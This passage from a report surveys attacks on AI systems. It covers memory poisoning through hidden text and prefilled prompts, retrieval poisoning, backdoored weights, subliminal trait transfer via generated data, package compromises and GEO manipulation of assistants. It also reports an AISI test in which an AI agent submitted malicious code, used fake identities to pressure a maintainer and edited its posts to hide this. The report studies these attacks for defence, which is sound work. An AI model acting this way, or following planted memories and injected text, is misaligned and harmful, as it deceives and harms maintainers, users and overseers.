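To attack an assistant through its memory, an attacker must first get it to save a false note. Many assistants search their memory the same way they search their documents, so the note, like a poisoned document, must then be retrieved and affect the answer.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested each of these steps. Their attacker controls only content that the user shows the assistant, such as a document or a web page. The attacker cannot see the model's instructions or the stored notes, and takes no part in later conversations. Hidden text in the content induces the assistant to save a false claim about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain server. The researchers used language models to develop one reusable template, so the attacker doesn't have to tailor the wording to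 each document.

They tried the template on 700 pairs of documents and false notes. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the notes, and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, saved 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted much better, saving only 15 of the 200 notes meant to change what an agent does.

The researchers tested retrieval and use separately, in new conversations where the false note was already in memory and the original document was gone. They then combined the steps to estimate how often the whole attack produced the intended behaviour. For systems in which a separate program manages the memory, the estimate was 41.0% to 73.9% in tests of ordinary conversation. For agents carrying out tasks related to the false note, it was up to 66%. The paper also gives a range of 60% to 89%, but its abstract applies this to what agents do after retrieving a note, while its introduction applies it to how often they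 retrieve one.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that, with clean memories, gave correct results on 91% to 97% of tasks. Without defences, poisoned memories shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards the attacker's goal. False notes from tools or other agents did more damage than those from the user. For the insurer, a false note that arrives with a garage's estimate may therefore be more dangerous than one that a customer types.

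An earlier attack needed even less access, using only ordinary questions to the agent. Its developers claimed that the agent stored the false record in over 95% of attempts and that the attack succeeded in over 70% on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that those tests mostly used idealised conditions. Such an attack threatens other people only if the agent shares its memory between users, because otherwise the false records affect only the attacker's own sessions.

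### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Ordinary businesses have already tried to plant notes in the memory of people's AI assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites, and similar links in emails, that open the user's own assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains a request to summarize the page, followed by a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future.

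Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found over 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts tried to store whole passages of advertising copy. One prompt targeted a web address easily confused with a well-known site.

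The researchers traced the practice to freely available tools, including a package called CiteMET. The tools' makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting websites to rank higher in search results. A company that uses such a button wants to reach anyone who clicks it, so the attempts were not tailored.

Microsoft observed attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many recommendations changed, nor did it measure any lasting effect on users' decisions. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a planted note is hypothetical. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Its warning that "your AI assistant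 may already be compromised" could be true for any one reader, but the study does not provide enough data to estimate how likely that is.

In response, Microsoft said it had added protections to its Copilot assistant and would add more. It filters known injection patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content, lets users view and delete saved memories, and monitors for new attacks. It also published searches that security teams can run to find suspicious links in email and Teams messages and see who clicked them. It advised users to check where such links lead and review what their assistants have stored.

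Separating instructions from outside content may help less here than with poisoned documents. A company wrote the message, but it appears in the box where the user types, so the assistant has good reason to treat it as the user's own request.

### The president and the rabies story

In June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search summary, Search Assist, stated that President Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community that posts absurd claims for AI systems to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison and puts its following at 46,000. According to Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), a fake news site that seems to run largely on AI then published the joke as news.

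AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist cited that site along with an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said the feature had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the result and planned updates.

Several accounts imply that the pranksters poisoned a model. AdNews writes that DuckDuckGo's language model "absorbed" the story. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, refers to poisoned training.

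Retrieval explains the answer better than training does. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and generates a short answer from what it finds. Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo also relies on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. For the story to have come from training, one of those companies would have had to collect it, train on it and release the result between 7 June and the first news reports on 25 June. There is no evidence that any model's weights changed.

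One user searched for "when did trump die of rabies". Hardly any genuine page could match that question, so the pranksters' false report had almost no competition. The closest true story was about an Ohio man who had died of the disease.

This was an unusual case of retrieval poisoning because the pranksters apparently did not write the page that Search Assist cited. Another automated system had already turned their joke into something that looked like journalism. A later model could still learn the story from web text, though nobody has shown that this has happened. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because its content is "clearly satire".

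### An old policy file

Suppose the insurer tightened its inspection rules in January, but last year's rulebook is still in a shared folder. The assistant finds the old rulebook and approves a repair that the new rules would have stopped. The insurer loses money as it would in the garage's fraud, even though nobody has attacked it.

Gary McGraw, who founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, calls this pollution and says in CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026) that it differs from poisoning "simply" in intent. The model receives the same kind of text in both cases, so users cannot tell from its answer alone whether anyone meant to mislead it.

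An old rulebook meets both conditions for a planted passage, even though no attacker tailored it. The search finds it easily because it uses the insurer's own vocabulary, and it reads as official because it once was. Splitting documents into passages can make the problem worse, because if "superseded" appears only on the title page, a passage from page nine reaches the model without that warning.

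Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, considers bad data hygiene a larger problem than deliberate poisoning. He describes companies feeding AI systems from old SharePoint folders, outdated manuals and conflicting databases "sitting in 13 different locations". Lee adds that most examples of deliberate poisoning are still proofs of concept. Patrick Fussell of IBM's X-Force security team likewise finds more concern about poisoning in academic studies than in public incident reports.

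The article includes one real case, described by Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker put a line in a malicious script telling any AI that there was "nothing to see here", expecting an analyst to paste the script into an AI tool and ask what it did. This is prompt injection, although Meyers calls it data poisoning.

Lee is probably right about frequency, since almost every company has outdated files and few have an enemy who edits their documents. But Lee gives no figures, and the small number of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Staff who find a wrong spending limit in an old folder will usually assume that somebody forgot to update it, and will correct it without asking who wrote it.

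Pollution may be far more common than poisoning, but neglected stores are also the easiest to poison. A sixth version of the garage list will hardly stand out when five already disagree. Nobody will notice a new file if nobody is responsible for the folder, and former contractors may still have permission to add one. A forged update like those in *ToxicRAG* would look natural among so many real ones. This is an inference, because the retrieval experiments described here used standard research collections rather than a company's untidy folders.

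Neglect of the folder doesn't by itself let outsiders change it, so the garage's ally may be unable to add or edit documents. But the ally could notice that the assistant still follows last year's rules and submit only claims that those rules allow. That would be a tailored attack without any poisoning. Deleting the old rulebook would stop this attack, but not one that uses a forged notice with a current date.

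## Contamination through shared models, packages and tools

The insurer can clean up its own files, but it didn't write most of the software that reads them. Its assistant runs on an outside developer's model and on packages that other people maintain for thousands of users. An attacker who changes the model or one of the packages can attack the insurer without breaking into its systems.

Ecosystem contamination is the compromise of a shared model, package, dataset or service that spreads to the organisations relying on it. Security engineers usually call this a supply-chain attack, but that term also covers an attack through one supplier on one customer. The definition used here requires spread, so it excludes a malicious model that nobody downloads and a supplier break-in that never affects customers.

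Developers publish each new version of a package in a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Many companies rebuild their software automatically and fetch the latest version each time, so a malicious release can be running at a company minutes later, before anyone there knows it exists. Installing a package also installs the other packages it needs, including some the company has never heard of.

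A hosted service can spread harm without customers installing a bad package. The supplier keeps access keys to its customers' systems in one place, so a thief who takes the keys can enter all of those systems. To clean up, the supplier can cancel every stolen key at once, whereas deleting a bad package from the registry doesn't remove the copies that companies have already installed.

### Code in the file, a backdoor in the weights, or a thief in the package

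News reports use "malicious model" for three problems that need different repairs.

| What the attacker changed | When it takes effect | What the attacker gains | Where it has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model file, so that it carries program code | When someone loads the file | Control of the computer that loads it | Real malicious uploads |
| The model's weights | When the trigger appears in the input | Wrong answers or harmful actions from the model | Experiments and demonstrations |
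| A package, script or connector around a sound model | When someone installs or runs it, or when a thief uses its keys | Passwords, keys and company data | Many real incidents |

Loading a model file in some formats can run an attacker's commands before the model is used. Python's pickle format, for example, stores an object as a list of steps for rebuilding it, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious files of this kind on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the weights and have no steps to run.

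A safetensors file can still hold a backdoor, because the harmful part is in the model's weights. A scanner that looks for malicious code won't detect it. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open model so that it named the wrong person as the first to walk on the moon, then uploaded it under a developer's name with one letter missing. That was a demonstration, and the other known examples, including the agents built by Hu and colleagues, also come from researchers. Attackers may prefer easier methods, but backdoors in weights are also hard to notice, because one that has not yet been triggered leaves no record, unlike a login with a stolen password.

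A compromise in the software around a model does not affect the quality of the model's answers. Replacing the model would not secure passwords stolen through that software, and a backdoor in the model's weights would remain even if the company changed its passwords.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In spring 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model almost word for word into a new Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The copy differed only in telling users to run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script displayed fake training output, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and, on Windows computers, installed a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. Because the command was hosted on another site, the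 attacker could replace it without changing the repository.

The theft therefore relied on a script alongside the model, not on the model's weights. Users who followed the instructions ran the script themselves.

HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, identified the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. By then it had reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer calls these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns.

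A download count records requests for files, and one program can make thousands of requests. A genuine download infected a computer only if the person then ran the script on Windows, since on other systems it failed silently. HiddenLayer gives no number of victims, and we can't estimate one from the download count. The count probably attracted victims, because a model at the top of the trending list looks popular and therefore safe.

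The campaign had started before the repository appeared. On 24 April, another account uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script, under names that borrowed from well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. HiddenLayer reported them 13 days later, after a seventh copy had become suspiciously popular.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that gives a company one connection to models from many developers and tracks spending. To do this, it holds the company's keys to each developer's service. It had over 95 million downloads a month when attackers compromised it, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article on Mozilla.ai's blog.

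Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a campaign that began on 19 March with Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. It continued with a worm on npm and with KICS, another scanner. It then reached LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, a communications package, on 27 March. LiteLLM also attributes its breach to the compromised Trivy. A group known as TeamPCP had stolen the credential that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. Each such theft can give attackers access to another package, which is how five compromises could happen in eight days.

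The two malicious versions sent passwords, cloud credentials and database logins to the attackers' server. Integrity360, a security company, dates the first to 10:39 UTC and the second to 10:52. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48 because a mistake in the second version made it keep starting copies of itself until their computer crashed. Without that mistake, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

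LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but in Integrity360's timeline nobody discovered the problem until 69 minutes after the first upload. LiteLLM may have counted from a different moment, though neither account explains the difference.

The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that the attack exposed over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines (automatic processes that build or test software). That is about 170 pipelines per organisation, so the pipeline count is a poor guide to how many companies were in danger. Both figures measure exposure, and the entry describes a risk of data breaches without counting any thefts.

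### LiteLLM again in October

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that the company moved to a new release process with isolated environments and stronger checks after the March attack. Seven months later, an attacker used that process to publish another malicious version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

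On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the leaked key. The agents' system held a credential for LiteLLM's code on GitHub so that agents could propose changes. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that this credential belonged to the organisation owner's account and was not restricted any further. An agent that only needed to propose changes could therefore alter everything. Within hours, the attacker had also taken two engineers' credentials.

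LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a physical device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker had two engineers' credentials and used one engineer's to start the release and the other's to approve it.

| 21 October, UTC | Event |
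|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker disables protections and points the release process at a lookalike copy of the code |
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 begins to appear on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Ready-to-run copies appear on two other sites |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM's download labels on the container site Docker Hub no longer lead to malicious copies |

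The malicious LiteLLM release was reported 27 minutes after publication, but the PyPI version stayed available for another 77 minutes. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, points out that outsiders had no obvious reason to doubt the release, because LiteLLM's official process had built and signed it. The credential-stealing code ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, whether or not it used LiteLLM.

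There is direct evidence that credentials stolen in the LiteLLM attack were used. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could reach. The 49,000 figure has the same weakness as any download count, and the number of companies that lost credentials isn't public. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), in *Contained*, LiteLLM's first statement on the attack, say customers on its private enterprise version were unaffected.

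### Packages that infect other packages

Some malicious packages spread on their own. They search each infected computer for credentials that can publish software, then use those credentials to release infected versions of the owner's packages. *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that version 0.5.144 of the npm package tensorlake contained a worm of this type in October.

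In May, a coordinated attack called Mini Shai-Hulud released malicious versions of over 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of them was the official package for connecting to models from Mistral, the French AI developer. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the attack, LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and never installs Mistral's package. A company can use the same model with or without Mistral's package, so knowing which models it uses does not reveal which of these packages it runs.

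Large developers can be victims too. A worm that spread through TanStack, a set of web-development packages, reached two OpenAI employees' devices. After an earlier attack through another package, OpenAI had begun to install settings "that would have prevented the download", but the company said these two devices had not yet received them, VentureBeat reports.

Amazon has linked the rise in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). One group is unlikely to be responsible for the whole rise, since investigators attribute the March campaign to TeamPCP and LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

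### The keys held by a sales chatbot

In August 2025, thieves reached hundreds of companies through Drift, a chatbot from the software company Salesloft, without any of the companies installing anything. Drift talks to visitors on a company's website and passes promising ones to its sales staff. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Each connection used an access token, a string of characters that lets one service act inside another without a password.

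Salesloft later said that an intruder had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. According to Google's threat researchers, the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Some customers confirmed that their data had been stolen. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, said the thieves had copied the text of its customer support cases. It found 104 of its own access tokens in that text, replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

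The thieves valued Drift for its connections and did not have to deceive or alter the chatbot's model. An ordinary web form with the same access to Salesforce would have served them equally well. But AI products tend to collect such connections, because an assistant is more useful when it can read the customer database, the calendar and the email.

### An AI agent that attacked a software project

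In July 2026 an AI agent tried to contaminate a real open-source project without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well models could attack a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the most serious sequence of events. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code.

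The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within an hour. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which covered seven models, and found 19 actions against real people or organisations in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent left public messages inviting other agents to cooperate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

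The test partly explains this behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also behaved this way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI acknowledges that its choices helped make the behaviour possible and says that the test conditions differ from those in which the public uses these models.

In August AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. In October it went further, writing that "no real-world harm was caused" but that the incident was still serious (AISI, 2026). Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

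It is harder to tell whether the model thought its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other developers. A company that monitors an agent by reading its reasoning could therefore find a reassuring explanation for a real attack.

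Newer Claude models attacked less. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this is because the models are better trained or because they recognise tests more often. Not all newer models from other developers have improved. GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). That test was entirely simulated, again with the developer's filters off.

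The agent failed because one maintainer read the code carefully. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of the cases. A criminal could direct an agent to do the same to many projects at once, and some maintainers would be busier or more trusting than this one.

### Can a mass compromise be tailored?

A contamination has several stages, and an attacker can tailor some of them and not others. Even a malicious package published for anyone to install can therefore be part of a tailored attack.

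An attacker can spread contaminated software widely and choose victims afterwards. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers put a backdoor into an update of SolarWinds' network-management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, and the US government later said the intruders had followed up at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. The attack became tailored only at those organisations, where the intruders studied what they had found and took what they wanted.

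But an attacker can choose victims without tailoring the attack to them. The October attacker who tested Amazon logins for access to AI models ran the same check on different accounts. The Drift thieves searched the exported data for passwords and keys, which would have been worth stealing from almost anyone. Both attackers were sorting victims by value. The Binance thieves, by contrast, caught an engineer with a search advert and then studied the engineer's company.

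An attacker can also tailor the attack before spreading it, by making the harmful part act only at one company. A package can check which network it is running on and do nothing elsewhere. A backdoored model can be limited to one company by an ordinary-text trigger like the one Hu and colleagues used. Other users then have the same contaminated package or model but no symptoms to report. This makes the attack harder to notice, whereas a crash on one computer was enough to expose the LiteLLM attack in March.

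Any of a package's thousands of users might find such a condition by reading the code, but a model's weights can't be read that way. A tailored backdoor in a popular shared model would therefore be harder to find than one in a package, though the attacker would first have to get companies to adopt the altered model. There is no public case of a tailored backdoor in a popular shared model.

Finally, attackers often tailor the break-in to a particular supplier even when they don't choose the victims downstream, who are mostly whichever companies install the compromised software. Mythos 5 researched particular maintainers and built its fake identities around them. The October attacker pointed LiteLLM's release process at a lookalike copy of its code and ran into a two-person rule that was only days old.

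To get a few repairs approved, the garage's ally could more plausibly buy the insurer's credentials from someone who had collected thousands of them. Contaminating a package used by thousands of companies would make little sense for so small a gain.

### Poison passed on through generated training data

Companies increasingly train models on text written by other models. The insurer might use a large "teacher" model to write 50,000 sample letters, then fine-tune a smaller, cheaper "student" model on them. If someone has poisoned the teacher, the student may learn the poisoned behavior from these letters, even though no attacker tampered with them directly.

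A backdoor with a rare trigger is less likely to spread this way, because all 50,000 letters will be clean examples unless the insurer's requests happen to contain the trigger. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* that training on generated text resists existing poisoning attacks for a similar reason. They then designed a way to hide poison inside ordinary training examples so that the first model reproduces it in text on other subjects. This greatly increased how often the poison reached the next model.

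A general preference needs no trigger and can spread through text that seems unrelated to it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the team removed those with sinister associations.

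The effect depended on teacher and student starting from the same weights, or nearly so, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose that both start from the same weights and that a small change d in those weights gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If training minimises the squared difference between the two, its first step moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

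d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any prompts, even strings of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's change or leaves it where it was. A student that started from different weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only small changes and a single small step, but the experiments show the effect after full fine-tuning.

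*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to more realistic datasets and reports that the attack worked across different models, including GPT-4.1, so the danger doesn't seem to be limited to models that share a starting point. The attack still worked after another model had paraphrased every example. Removing suspicious examples didn't stop it, even when the defender knew exactly how the data had been poisoned.

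These are laboratory results, and there is no public record of poison passing from one company's model to another's through generated text. But the conditions for it are common. Thousands of companies adapt the same few open models, and many share both the adapted versions and the data those versions generated. If the insurer downloads sample claim letters, reading every letter may not reveal a problem. It would also need to know which model generated them and who had trained that model.

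## How an attack on AI damages a company's brand

The attacks described so far reach a company through its records, software or money. An attacker can also try to change what people outside the company believe about it. If drivers read in a popular AI assistant's answers that the insurer refuses honest claims, some will buy their next policy elsewhere, even though nobody has tampered with the insurer's systems.

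Brand compromise means that a company's name loses trust it deserved because somebody manipulated an AI system or imitated the company to people who use AI. This is a working definition, and it leaves out deserved damage. If an assistant accurately reports that the insurer loses most of its court cases, the insurer's reputation suffers, but nobody has compromised its brand. Brand compromise happens in three ways:

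- An attacker makes the company's own AI speak against its interests.
- An attacker leads outside assistants to misdescribe the company or to send its customers to fraudsters.
- Criminals use the company's name to spread malicious AI products.

### Tay, Grok and a chatbot that was simply wrong

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that it expected to improve by talking to people on Twitter. Within a day, users had got Tay to post racist and other offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In an apology quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Lee said Microsoft had filtered and stress-tested Tay before its release.

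According to PCWorld, Lee did not explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated the phrases and learned them. If Tay did learn them, this was data poisoning, and the attackers needed only a Twitter account to do it. Otherwise, Tay was following instructions that it should have refused.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, caused a similar scandal on 14 May 2025 by telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, that somebody had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

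The edit to Grok's prompt was crude, and users noticed it quickly because Grok raised the same subject in unrelated conversations. CodeWall's agent could also have edited the prompt of McKinsey's assistant, Lilli.

xAI called the change "unauthorized" but gave no motive for it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company also didn't say what had happened to the people responsible. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an insider meant to embarrass xAI or skipped the approval process for some other reason. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February. After the later incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts and promised that employees would no longer be able to change them without a review.

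Two months later, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and no attacker seems to have been involved. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links the incident to changes xAI had made to Grok's instructions, and xAI removed one of them.

A company's chatbot can also mislead a customer through an ordinary error. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to a grandmother's funeral, that customers could claim the bereavement discount after the trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

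After an AI system gives a wrong answer, the company has to find out whether an attacker or its own error caused it, because the two need different fixes. Better testing would have helped Air Canada, for example, but it would not remove an insider who can edit the prompt.

### How assistants choose what to say about a company

A company can choose the data its own chatbot uses, but it has much less influence over general assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer partly from their training data and partly from web pages they look up.

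Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about home internet in the US and 55 about specialised business software to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day for 90 days, and collected 158,099 answers. They used small models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the consumer apps.

They then repeated the questions using a method that showed ChatGPT's searches. For each question about home internet, ChatGPT generated roughly four search queries, consulted 26 pages on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. Every page it cited came from its own search results, and 97% of the pages it retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 for the same queries. A company that monitors only its Google ranking may therefore miss the pages ChatGPT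 retrieves about it.

When ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the question had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand in 46% of cases. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) also warns that a displayed link may have an uncertain connection to the text beside it. A company that finds a false claim about itself in an answer therefore can't assume that the links will lead to whoever planted it.

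*The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that assistants mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth of their sector 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Little-known companies depend more on what a search finds. Among the small software vendors that Chen and Koudas studied, a cited third-party page that named the vendor was associated with about 40 times higher odds of ChatGPT naming it, compared with about four times for large internet providers. These are correlations, but they suggest that planted pages can affect a small company's reputation more than a large one's, for better or worse.

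Most of the pages that AI assistants cite belong to someone other than the company. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) found that companies' official sites accounted for 12.9% of a large sample of citations by Chinese assistants, while news media, industry portals, social media and independent writers together made up about 69%.

### What planted posts achieve

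Many of the sites that AI assistants cite let strangers publish. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, collected 17,211 citations from ten assistants and tried to open accounts on 22 of the cited publishing sites. On 15 of them, both opening an account and posting were easy or moderately difficult.

They then published 27 articles on nine sites that the assistants often cited. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on an existing subject, and each contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the team could recognise in an answer. For a week, the team asked all ten assistants about these topics.

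Eight of the ten assistants cited the articles on the invented concept. Across all three topics and the whole week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its distinctive claims. The study's higher rates, such as 62.9% for citing articles on the invented concept, are based only on answers from the day an assistant first cited an article on that topic.

The opinion topic is the most relevant to a real company, because other people had already written about it. Only 16 answers cited the planted opinion articles, or around 5% if the 1,004 answers were split about evenly between the topics. After an assistant had first cited one of these articles, only three answers repeated its distinctive claims. An invented concept has no competing pages in a search, and the joke about the president's rabies had almost none, but a false story about Boeing has to compete with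 thousands of genuine pages. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their method can reliably change any answer an attacker chooses.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In five matched tests on obscure places, one article on a favoured site always appeared in the assistants' answers before its counterpart on a neglected site. The most successful neglected site appeared only after it had 20 articles, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog got no citations within a week.

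AI assistants can keep citing a planted page after it has been deleted. The team deleted its articles after 11 days, but Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, still cited them on each of the four remaining days of the experiment. A company that persuades a website to take down a false story should therefore keep checking assistants' answers.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026, Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights broadcast exposed firms that sell this service, which the trade calls generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimisation. CGTN (2026), the English-language outlet of the broadcaster's parent group, confirms the investigation and reports that some providers place large numbers of promotional articles on major websites to influence AI recommendations.

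In a demonstration, an industry insider made up a smart wristband called the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and used a commercial program, the Liqing GEO system, to write and publish more than a dozen articles about it. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that within hours, two leading AI models began recommending the wristband when asked about wearable devices. According to China Media Project (2026), one chatbot recommended it within hours and several platforms did so within three days.

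This goes further than the invented concept, because real wristbands already compete for a place in answers about wearable devices. The broadcaster showed its successes but did not say how many questions it had asked, so the success rate is unknown.

China Media Project, which studies Chinese media critically, considers the harm to consumers real. It also argues that the state uses the phrase "AI poisoning" to justify wider control over information, while building its own political bias into Chinese models. It reports that three-month subscriptions to GEO services cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider claimed to have more than 200 clients and guaranteed a place among an assistant's top three recommendations. Its founder said business customers "all hope others won't engage in AI poisoning" while doing it themselves.

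After the broadcast, ByteDance said that such systems had not affected Doubao, according to Cheng. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment the following month, and Doubao repeated their invented claims more readily than any other assistant. The researchers also paid a provider $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes the provider had published 13 posts, and an hour later Doubao cited one of them and repeated its made-up terms. ByteDance may have meant only the Liqing program, but Doubao was clearly vulnerable to the method.

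The broadcast doesn't seem to have ended the trade. In June, Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found providers selling similar services described in gentler terms, such as improving the "accuracy" of how AI models understand a brand. The buyers include many small and new brands that can't afford large advertising campaigns.

### When the planted material is true

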